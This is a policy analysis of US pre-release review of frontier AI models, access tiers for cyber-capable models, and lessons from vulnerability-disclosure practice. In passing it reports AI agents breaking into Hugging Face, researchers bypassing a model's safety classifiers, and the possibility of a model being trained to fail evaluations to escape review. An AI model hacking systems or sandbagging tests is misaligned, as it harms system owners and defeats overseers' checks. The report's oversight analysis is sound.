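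Nolan (2026) collects reports on the framework in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework apparently covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present a "national security risk", and it appears to leave out open-weight models. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. National security risk could include biology, so the framework may cover more than the cyber tests in the order.

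Companies were reportedly told to submit a model as close to its launch version as possible. This avoids approving a version that later changes, but it leaves little time for repairs, so a serious finding will usually delay the launch. A mixed group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, runs the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees would have limited use of the model, according to an Axios report that Nolan cites.

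Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. It wanted the framework itself, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

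The group did obtain a list of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI disputes, summarises the list:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

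The list shows that the messages about partners began five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was already approving customers for particular models without it. Officials said they withheld the partners' names because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that companies propose partners and the government approves them.

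When Protect Democracy asked for records on the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse, the government pointed to the draft order of 24 May, written three days after Trump rejected the earlier version and nine days before he signed the final one. The draft reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits. The government identified no later analysis. The list of records also contains nothing described as terms for joining the clearinghouse, which is called GOLD EAGLE in the lawsuit.

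It is not known which companies have submitted models. In late August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of a government check before release, though the check took place in June and July, before officials had completed the framework. OpenAI had planned to offer the model to everyone at once. It showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and they asked it to start with a small group. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI opened a preview to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally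 available as fast as it could.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The quotations and dates appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI objected to making this the norm and described the limited preview as a "short-term step". Its statement suggests it had only told the government who the partners were. The records withheld from Protect Democracy describe partners as "cleared", which is closer to approval. The earliest of those messages are from the day before the preview, so some may concern GPT-5.6.

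How much a delay of only twelve days achieved depends on who used the time. Suppose fixes for known flaws already existed. If a closely managed group of systems installs half of its missing fixes every week, twelve days protects about 70% of the systems still at risk. If installing half takes 90 days, as in much of the economy, the delay protects about 9%. Officials did not say which systems they had in mind, or what they learned about the model between 26 June and 8 July that made it safe to release. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that nobody knows what made either company's models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

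### What the companies have promised

When Anthropic settled with the Commerce Department at the end of June, it promised early access to its future models and their safeguards. Access to safeguards goes beyond the executive order, which covers only tests of what a model can do. Testing only Fable 5's capabilities would not have revealed the issue in the June dispute.

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a broader set of promises in a two-page document at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Other outlets call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of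 OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking systems.
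- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent directors** that receives reports from all of the above.

None of these layers gives the government a part in release decisions, but they do cover biology and the training period, which the executive order does not. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already doing some of what they promised or had already said they would. Trump called the document "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the reporters that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. The Cato Institute viewed this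 agreement more favorably than the release process. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) considers the agreement a positive step in many ways.

The commitment had no deadlines at first. The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, took charge of following it up. It began work in October with a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December it agreed on deadlines with the six companies. By 31 December each must form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee meeting.

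These dates make it easier to check whether a company has acted, but not to judge the quality of the result. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer could therefore meet all of its own deadlines and release several models before an auditor had reported on any of them. The companies also hire the auditors themselves.

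### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built a licensing system without asking Congress. It says that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because officials now set the standard a model must meet, choose who may use it early and decide when the public gets it. Adam Conner wrote both that analysis and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article whose full title makes the same charge, so the two articles are the view of one critic. But two critics on the right agree with him. Londoño calls the process "a licensing system in disguise", and Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told reporters much the same.

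The administration responds that participation is voluntary, and the order supports this, since nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On the day he signed the Joint Commitment, Trump promised never to stifle the technology and said companies understood they had to police themselves.

The order's licensing clause only prevents officials from treating the review provisions as authority to require a licence. They keep their powers under other laws, including export-control law. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic could not have gone to court on 12 June and argued that the president had ruled out licensing ten days earlier.

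In practice, a licence means a developer needs permission to release a model, officials can refuse it, and releasing without it brings a penalty. OpenAI waited for permission in June and July. In the spring, officials had refused to let Anthropic give Mythos Preview to more companies. Kessler implied a penalty in a remark to Congress about the export bureau's tools.

Anthropic says it worked with officials on testing Fable 5 before the launch, so its case does not clearly support Londoño's inference that companies which refuse testing will probably face retaliation. If Anthropic is right, the June order showed that a company could cooperate and still lose its product. In that respect the process is worse for developers than a licence, which normally protects its holder until the issuer formally revokes it.

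"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to two companies in June and July, but it is less clear that the term describes the process since August. No developer is publicly known to have declined a review and released a covered model anyway, so nobody outside the government can say what would happen if one did. The system does not seem to apply to developers that publish their models' weights.

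Londoño does not want an agency that approves AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but he thinks the present arrangement may be worse, because such an agency would have to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but it objects to officials' unchecked discretion. It gives the hypothetical example of officials clearing the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public could not find out if it did, because the partner list is secret.

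### Secrecy and smaller developers

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the test tasks could train its model to fail them and so escape designation. A list of trusted partners would show spies and criminals which organisations had access to the model. The government defends the secrecy of the whole framework on similar grounds, stating that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The records that developers hand over also need protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that storing so many sensitive details in federal systems could attract attackers.

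These reasons are much weaker for the rules of the process. A developer could know what "state-of-the-art" means, who decides, how long the decision takes and how to contest it without learning any test questions. The government maintains that it cannot release any part of the seven pages. That claim is hard for outsiders to assess, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on it. Officials did discuss the framework with several companies, which suggests that at least some of it could be shared, although those companies may have sent people with security clearances.

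Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the framework, so the others have to guess at its terms. A small developer with a strong new model cannot tell whether to expect a month's review, so it cannot promise its customers a release date. The large developers know the terms and have staff who deal with officials regularly. Participation can also bring them closer cooperation with security agencies, though the Congressional Research Service notes that they may have to answer probing questions about how they build and test their models.

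The voluntary review excludes open-weight models, but some of their developers are unsure whether they could still choose to submit one. They fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". If so, the process could affect the market even though it imposes no requirements on them. Officials could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the definitions and the procedure while keeping the tests and the partners' names secret.

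### How many reviews the government could run

Reviews need people, and the number under way at once depends on how many models arrive and how long each one takes. Assume 30 reviews a year, each lasting the full 30 days:

30 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5 reviews under way at any time

Developers do not space out their launches, so the government has to plan for busy periods. If models arrive at random, four or more reviews would be under way nearly a quarter of the time, which is too many for three teams. The government would need five teams to have enough 95% of the time.

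| Reviews a year | Days per review | Average under way | Teams needed to cope 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 (as with GPT-5.6) | 1.0 | 3 |
| 30 | 30 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 60 | 30 | 4.9 | 9 |
| 30 | 90 (the rejected draft) | 7.4 | 12 |

Even this is probably optimistic, because competitors tend to respond to one another's launches with their own. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both came out in November 2026.

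If each team has eight specialists, thirty month-long reviews a year would occupy 20 people on average and 40 in busy periods. The EU's AI Office had 38 people in its safety team in July, and they have other work besides testing. The US government has given no headcount for its reviews, and the NSA does not disclose how many people it employs. The NSA is certainly much larger than the AI Office, but only some of its staff will know how to test a frontier model. Computing power may also be a limit, since Anthropic's offer in June to supply some would have had little point if the government already had plenty.

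When every review team is busy, a developer in a voluntary process can release its model without a review, or officials can phone and ask it to wait. A shortage of reviewers can therefore turn a 30-day limit into a longer delay. Cutting each review to 12 days would avoid that, but the search for weaknesses would be less thorough.

### Who tests first

The administration has also tried to influence which governments see a model first. In September, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US systems were secure. The motive is understandable, because every additional copy or account is another way for a model to leak while American networks are still vulnerable.

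If UK AISI has to wait to test a model, the United States could also lose a second opinion while there is still time to change the launch. UK AISI's brief test of Fable 5 before its launch gave an early sign that someone might get past the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers soon did.

The delay has no fixed end because officials have not explained when they would consider US systems secure. If each government needs 30 days to test a model, testing in turn takes 60 days instead of the 30 needed to test at the same time. A developer racing its competitors would be tempted to launch after the first 30 days and let the British test a model already on sale. Conner lists as an open question whether the August framework itself prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

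China has had a more formal system for longer. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies whose services could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, these companies need approval before launch. Censorship is a central aim, so Chinese approval is not evidence that anyone has tested a model's hacking skills as the NSA would. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to that public.

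### Models that stay inside the company

The American process has a similar gap for models that a company intends to keep for itself. A developer can ask about a model still under development, but the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release, which these models don't have. The internal research model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face was one of them.

A model cleared for release can still cause problems when its developer uses it internally. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July. Two days later, agents running partly on Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models, began breaking into Hugging Face. The officials had approved the model for sale, but their approval did not cover OpenAI's use of it in its own tests.

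The reported limit on employees' access during a review would close a small part of the gap, since it would last one month and cover only models that a developer has submitted. The Joint Commitment goes further, because its internal controls apply during training and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems. But the company operates those controls, and the government learns about a failure only if the company reports it. The NSA wants access to "all" models, which might include internal ones, but the order gives the agency no power to require it.

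Tighter review of releases could make this gap more important. A developer that expected a long delay could keep its strongest model in-house, use it to write code and train its next model, and submit a weaker version for review.

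## Access by stages and by type of user

Officials who review a model do not have to choose between letting everyone use it and letting nobody use it. Developers already release some models in stages or give different users different versions. They can combine these options:

| Option | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | The developer gives the model only to organisations it has checked | Mythos Preview |
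| Head start for defenders | Vetted users get the model first, and everyone else gets it later | GPT-5.6, for twelve days |
| Weaker answers for unverified users | Classifiers block some requests or pass them to an older model | Fable 5 |
| Identity checks | Users prove who they are before the developer relaxes the safeguards | Anthropic's and OpenAI's verification programmes |
| Usage limits | The developer caps the number of requests or restricts a user to agreed targets | Agreed testing scopes in OpenAI's programme |
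| Reversible release | The model runs only on servers the developer controls, so it can cut off one user or all of them | Every model above |

Usage limits can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of getting past a safeguard. At the 0.3% success rate used earlier, that chance is about 6% with 20 attempts and 95% with 1,000. Limits work much better with identity checks, which make it harder to get around them by opening many accounts.

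Giving users weaker answers causes resentment if the developer hides it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic showed users when it switched them to the older model, except when a classifier flagged possible distillation. AI researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

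### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic itself chose the first Glasswing members, which build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. The members it added in June were in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. New members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). For later expansions, Anthropic planned to favour essential infrastructure, critical open-source projects and safety testers.

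CISA, the main US agency for civilian cyber defence, was not among the first to get full access to Mythos Preview. The agency received it around 10 June, two months after the launch, and still had no clear guidance from the White House a week later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security professionals its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October 2026 it replaced both arrangements with a larger version of that programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models still block most cyber work, while verified users choose among three tiers that all include Mythos 5.1. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, describes how they differ:

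- **Defense Access** is for monitoring networks, responding to intrusions and analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers.
- **Red Team Access** is for authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. Only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks and the strictest requirements for identity checks and security.

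*ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself reviews applications to its Cyber Verification Program and bans some uses for everyone. Cycode, a security company in the programme, lists writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk among the banned uses. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as a trade, in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

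Anthropic has since extended the approach to biology. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November to approved security and life-science organisations, at the same price as the public Fable 5.2. Access to the less restricted version therefore depends on approval rather than price.

Some customers can benefit from a Mythos model without joining. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, companies on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, a product that also suggests patches. This gives them help with one task, not unrestricted use of the model.

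### OpenAI's trusted access

According to TechInformed, OpenAI argued in April that advanced models should reach many defenders under tighter controls, rather than a small group of approved organisations. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is based on the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

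OpenAI also limits who can use its most permissive models. When it upgraded GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, only vetted security companies and researchers could use the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

In August OpenAI expanded a scheme in which partner companies use its models on their customers' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the partners. Daybreak Blue covers a broad range of defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers red-teaming and penetration testing under closer supervision. Depending on the job, safeguards can include identity verification, an agreed list of systems to test, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

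The customer gets the partner's help but no direct access to the model. A hospital can therefore benefit without passing OpenAI's checks or hiring specialists, but OpenAI has to trust the partner to confirm that the customer owns the systems it wants tested.

### What Glasswing has found

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most of the project's partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

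By October the project had found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to 三村 (2026) in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*, a Japanese security-news article. Anthropic's public dashboard for open-source software listed only about 6,000 confirmed flaws in early November. If both totals use the same definition, about 95% of the flaws are in places the dashboard does not cover, such as the partners' own products.

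The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic says that publishing details before users have installed the fixes would help attackers, and the software industry usually waits 90 days for the same reason. But a count of how many flaws each partner has fixed would help an attacker very little, so Anthropic and its partners could publish those counts sooner.

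### The government's list of 26 June

During the June dispute, the government drew up its own access list. Lutnick's letter of 26 June dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

The annex covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies (Quartz, 2026). Earlier that month, about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic described the approved group as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

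Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had cybersecurity safeguards and Mythos 5 did not. This makes sense if officials trusted the approved users more than they trusted the classifiers, which Amazon's researchers had just bypassed. But officials published no criteria for the list of approved users, and Lutnick noted that he could change it at any time or require licences again, according to The State of AI. The list applied for only four days, until the department lifted its controls on both models.

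The government approved access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview customer by customer, as Stan reported. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI also acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). This uncertainty is a good reason to start with a small group, because the developer can learn from real use while it can still change course.

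### What a head start buys

A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose they know about a certain set of flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every eight weeks. The formula used earlier for installing patches then gives the share they have fixed after t weeks:

1 − 0.5^(t/8)

If half of the remaining flaws are fixed every eight weeks, about 41% are fixed after six weeks and 75% after sixteen. The eight-week figure is an assumption, and a flaw counts as fixed once a patch exists, even if users haven't installed it. The last column below assumes that in each 90-day period, half of the users who still lack a patch install it, which is close to the pace Moody's found.

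| Head start | Flaws with a patch | Flaws with a patch, if a fifth can never be fixed | Vulnerable copies with the patch installed, if every flaw can be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 16% | 13% | 1% |
| 6 weeks | 41% | 32% | 6% |
| 9 weeks | 54% | 43% | 13% |
| 16 weeks | 75% | 60% | 29% |
| 20 weeks | 82% | 66% | 39% |
| 52 weeks | 99% | 79% | 86% |

A head start is most valuable in its first weeks for companies that write and run their own software. They fix half of the flaws in the first eight weeks and only a quarter in the next eight, though both periods keep honest users waiting equally long for the model. A short head start achieves almost nothing for everyone else, because they cannot install patches until someone writes them.

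The nine-week row matches the head start that Glasswing members had over the public. In June, Anthropic expected models with similar cyber skills to become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Defenders had less time than that, because Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, about 20 weeks after Mythos Preview appeared.

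The eight-week assumption looks too optimistic for open-source software. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. At the assumed pace, they would have reached 14% in less than two weeks. By November, they had patched only about one in eight of all reported findings. Companies fix their own code faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security launched, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with an older model, Opus 4.7.

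### Flaws that remain however long defenders wait

Some equipment will never get a patch. The manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting the product, while owners keep hospital scanners and factory controllers running for decades because replacements are expensive. Other machines can take a patch only if someone halts a production line to test and install it. Owners have to replace such equipment or isolate it from the internet. A longer head start gives them more time to do this but doesn't increase their incentive to do it.

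The formula is based on a fixed number of flaws, but open-source maintainers, many of them unpaid, keep receiving reports of new ones found by models. If 15 valid reports arrive each week and volunteers can fix 10 flaws, the backlog grows by five a week, or 80 in 16 weeks. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

More money and staff would help these projects more than a longer wait. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of the work. The credits should help with tasks a model can do, but someone who knows the project still has to review and accept each change.

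### Stolen accounts

Each new member of an access programme is another target for thieves. Suppose each vetted organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider into its account, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is then about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200.

In June, the White House suspected Chinese access to Mythos. It is not known whether any such access began with a stolen account, but the break-in at Hugging Face began with exposed login details.

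Anthropic has tightened its rules for users with Defense Access, who must adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, according to PyTorchKR. An API key works like a password for software, so anyone who copies it can use the account. If a thief still gets in, Anthropic can close the account and check the retained records for what the thief asked. It can't undo an attack already carried out, but it could do far less if the model's weights were stolen.

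### Power in a few hands

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects that gated releases and export controls concentrate power over AI in a few companies and US agencies. It also argues that restrictions divert money and attention from patching and more resilient infrastructure, even though other developers will soon offer similar models. The administration proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million in the same year that it restricted Mythos. The center concedes that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right because it was the first model of its kind, but worries about the precedent.

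Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out in April that Anthropic alone had decided to hold Mythos Preview back, and that no regulator could have made it do so.

The complaint about money is mainly about how governments use a head start. Restricting a model gives time for patching, but cutting the agency that coordinates the patching wastes that time. The complaint about power is harder to answer. If companies keep the list, their managers choose who gets the best protection, whereas officials who keep it gain power over both the developers and their customers. An expiry date would limit either kind of power because whoever controls access would have to justify each extension.

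Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, would remove most access restrictions. He wants developers to offer advanced cyber capabilities widely through closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power.

His proposal depends on what share of failed attempts the developer's monitoring catches, because an attacker's chances rise steeply as that share falls. A developer should therefore show a good detection rate before opening its model to everyone.

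### Small defenders, allies and favourites

Glasswing began with some of the world's largest companies. By June only a few Indian organisations had joined, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* notes that their names were not public. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain vetted US organisations, according to PyTorchKR. Allies had already seen in June that the US government could suddenly cut off their access.

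Both companies have since tried to reach more defenders. Anthropic's lowest tier is open to individuals, and OpenAI's partners can serve organisations with no security team. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the US and abroad. It is too early to judge the results, and small organisations lack more than access. *The Defense Factory* describes how OpenAI recently mobilised more than 250 people to find and fix flaws in its own systems. A town's water utility does not have the staff for a similar effort, even with a free account.

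Officials who approve customers one at a time can also reward friends and punish critics, as the Center for American Progress warned. To make that harder, they could publish their criteria, the number of applicants they refused and the usual reasons for refusal, without naming any members. Developers should do the same, since they could favour their biggest customers or turn away a rival.

### Two proposals for helping defenders

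On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for cyber defence. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. It uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for stronger security standards across the industry.

OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of frontier models, companies that host models, companies that offer them to the public, and users. It also wants governments to help modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions. The plan covers insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as well as access to advanced AI for defenders. OpenAI sells such access, so it has a commercial interest in recommending it. The attention to maintenance is welcome, because giving defenders early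 access cannot clear the maintenance backlog.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that ordinary safeguards fail against attackers who control open-weight models, so defenders must develop offensive AI agents. They propose that developers confine these agents to audited cyber ranges, release them in stages according to their capabilities, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend.

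The last step may be the hardest, because a defensive agent that can find a flaw and prove it is real already does much of an attacker's work. The earlier steps are more practical if the ranges are isolated. The ranges in UK AISI's and OpenAI's tests were not isolated.

### Why tiers give only a delay for open-weight models

Access tiers work only while the developer or a trusted partner runs the model. Once the weights are public, every user effectively has the highest tier, because nobody can check identities, limit requests or close accounts when users run the model on their own computers. Companies that host open-weight models can still check their customers, and OpenAI's blueprint would give them security duties, but an attacker with enough hardware can run the model without a host.

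The developer can still give defenders the model before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Under the assumptions in the table, Z.ai's two-week delay would be long enough to patch 16% of the known flaws, but users would have installed the patches on only about 1% of vulnerable copies. A delay of several months would achieve much more, unless another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime.

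## How governments have handled other repeated security decisions

US officials made comparable decisions for decades before they restricted an AI model. They had to choose whether to reveal software flaws so they could be fixed or keep them secret for US spies to use. They also had to decide whether to fund research that makes viruses more dangerous, although nobody could measure the risk. In the 1990s they limited exports of encryption that foreign companies were also selling. A government committee still decides several hundred foreign-investment cases a year, mostly in secret, within deadlines set by Congress.

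### Disclosing or keeping a software flaw

When the NSA finds a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can either tell the maker, who then fixes it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on foreign targets. Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the flaw.

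For several years, agencies mostly did not use the procedure. Healey (2016), a Columbia University researcher, quotes a former White House official who called it "dormant" in the years after 2010, when the NSA reviewed its own discoveries without formally including other agencies. In January 2014, President Obama moved the decision to the National Security Council (NSC). The Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017, after attackers used lost government hacking tools in large attacks, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

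Under the charter, ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. The CIA mostly wants to use flaws, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury mostly want to see them fixed, and Defense and Homeland Security have interests on both sides. An NSC official chairs the board, and the NSA acts as its secretariat. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out how a case proceeds:

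1. The agency that found the flaw describes it and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
4. If they can't agree, the board votes.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to keep it, members reconsider every year.

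An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior NSC committees and ultimately to the president. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw it has kept secret, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

The charter's default is to disclose a flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Board members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the value of the intelligence the flaw could provide and whether the government could get it another way. They also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with allies. Short of full disclosure, the board can warn only selected organisations or limit how agencies use the flaw.

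The review process has large exceptions. Agencies don't have to submit a flaw for review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar understanding, though they must report it to the chair. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Healey explains that the FBI bought only the use of the tool, so officials knew too little about the underlying flaw to see any point in a review.

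### What the disclosure figures leave out

In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed 91% of the security flaws that went through its internal review. Healey points out that this figure covered only products made or used in the United States, and left out flaws that the agency considered trivial or that affected obsolete software. The makers had fixed some of the other 9% before the NSA could disclose them. According to a leaked figure, the White House reviewed about 100 flaws in one year, probably 2015, and kept only about two for offensive use. Healey estimated that the government had kept dozens a year before 2014 and fewer than ten a year afterwards.

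Because some flaws are exempt from review, the official disclosure rate could be much higher than the share of all flaws the government discloses. Suppose the board reviews 100 flaws and discloses 91, while agencies keep another 50 that are exempt. The official rate would be 91%, but the government would have disclosed only about 61% of the 150 flaws it had.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first official count in its one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. The board was considering 29 of them for the first time and had kept the other ten secret in earlier years. The page does not give the number kept secret, and the intelligence agencies do not record how many of the disclosed flaws were patched. Zero Day noted that Congress had required such reports going back to 2018, but the government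 had published only this one.

The ten older flaws suggest that the annual reconsideration has some effect, but they are hard to reconcile with the claimed disclosure rate. If the board discloses 90% of new cases, its 29 new disclosures imply that it kept about three flaws that year, so the ten older ones amount to about three years' worth of kept flaws. The board may have been clearing a backlog from before 2014, or it may keep more than it says. Schwartz and Knake, who had both worked on the NSC, argued in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) that officials could publish such figures, including how long they keep flaws, without compromising intelligence sources.

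The process has had some clear successes. In January 2020, the NSA publicly reported to Microsoft a critical flaw in Windows 10 that could have let attackers disguise malicious software as legitimate code (Loomis and Scott, 2021, *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*). EternalBlue, an NSA tool for attacking Windows, shows the harm that keeping a flaw secret for too long can do. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years before a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, the group published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals.

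AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret because other people are more likely to find it. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25%. If AI raised the annual rate to 50%, the five-year chance would be 97%. *After the Flood* (2026), by Daniel, who chaired the board under Obama, and Healey, argues that the process must change to handle the large number of flaws AI will discover.

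The board reviewed about eight flaws a month in the year of the leaked figure. In the seven months to November 2026, outside firms confirmed roughly 860 flaws a month found by Anthropic's models alone. If government agencies used such models on the same scale, a board that votes on each flaw could not keep up.

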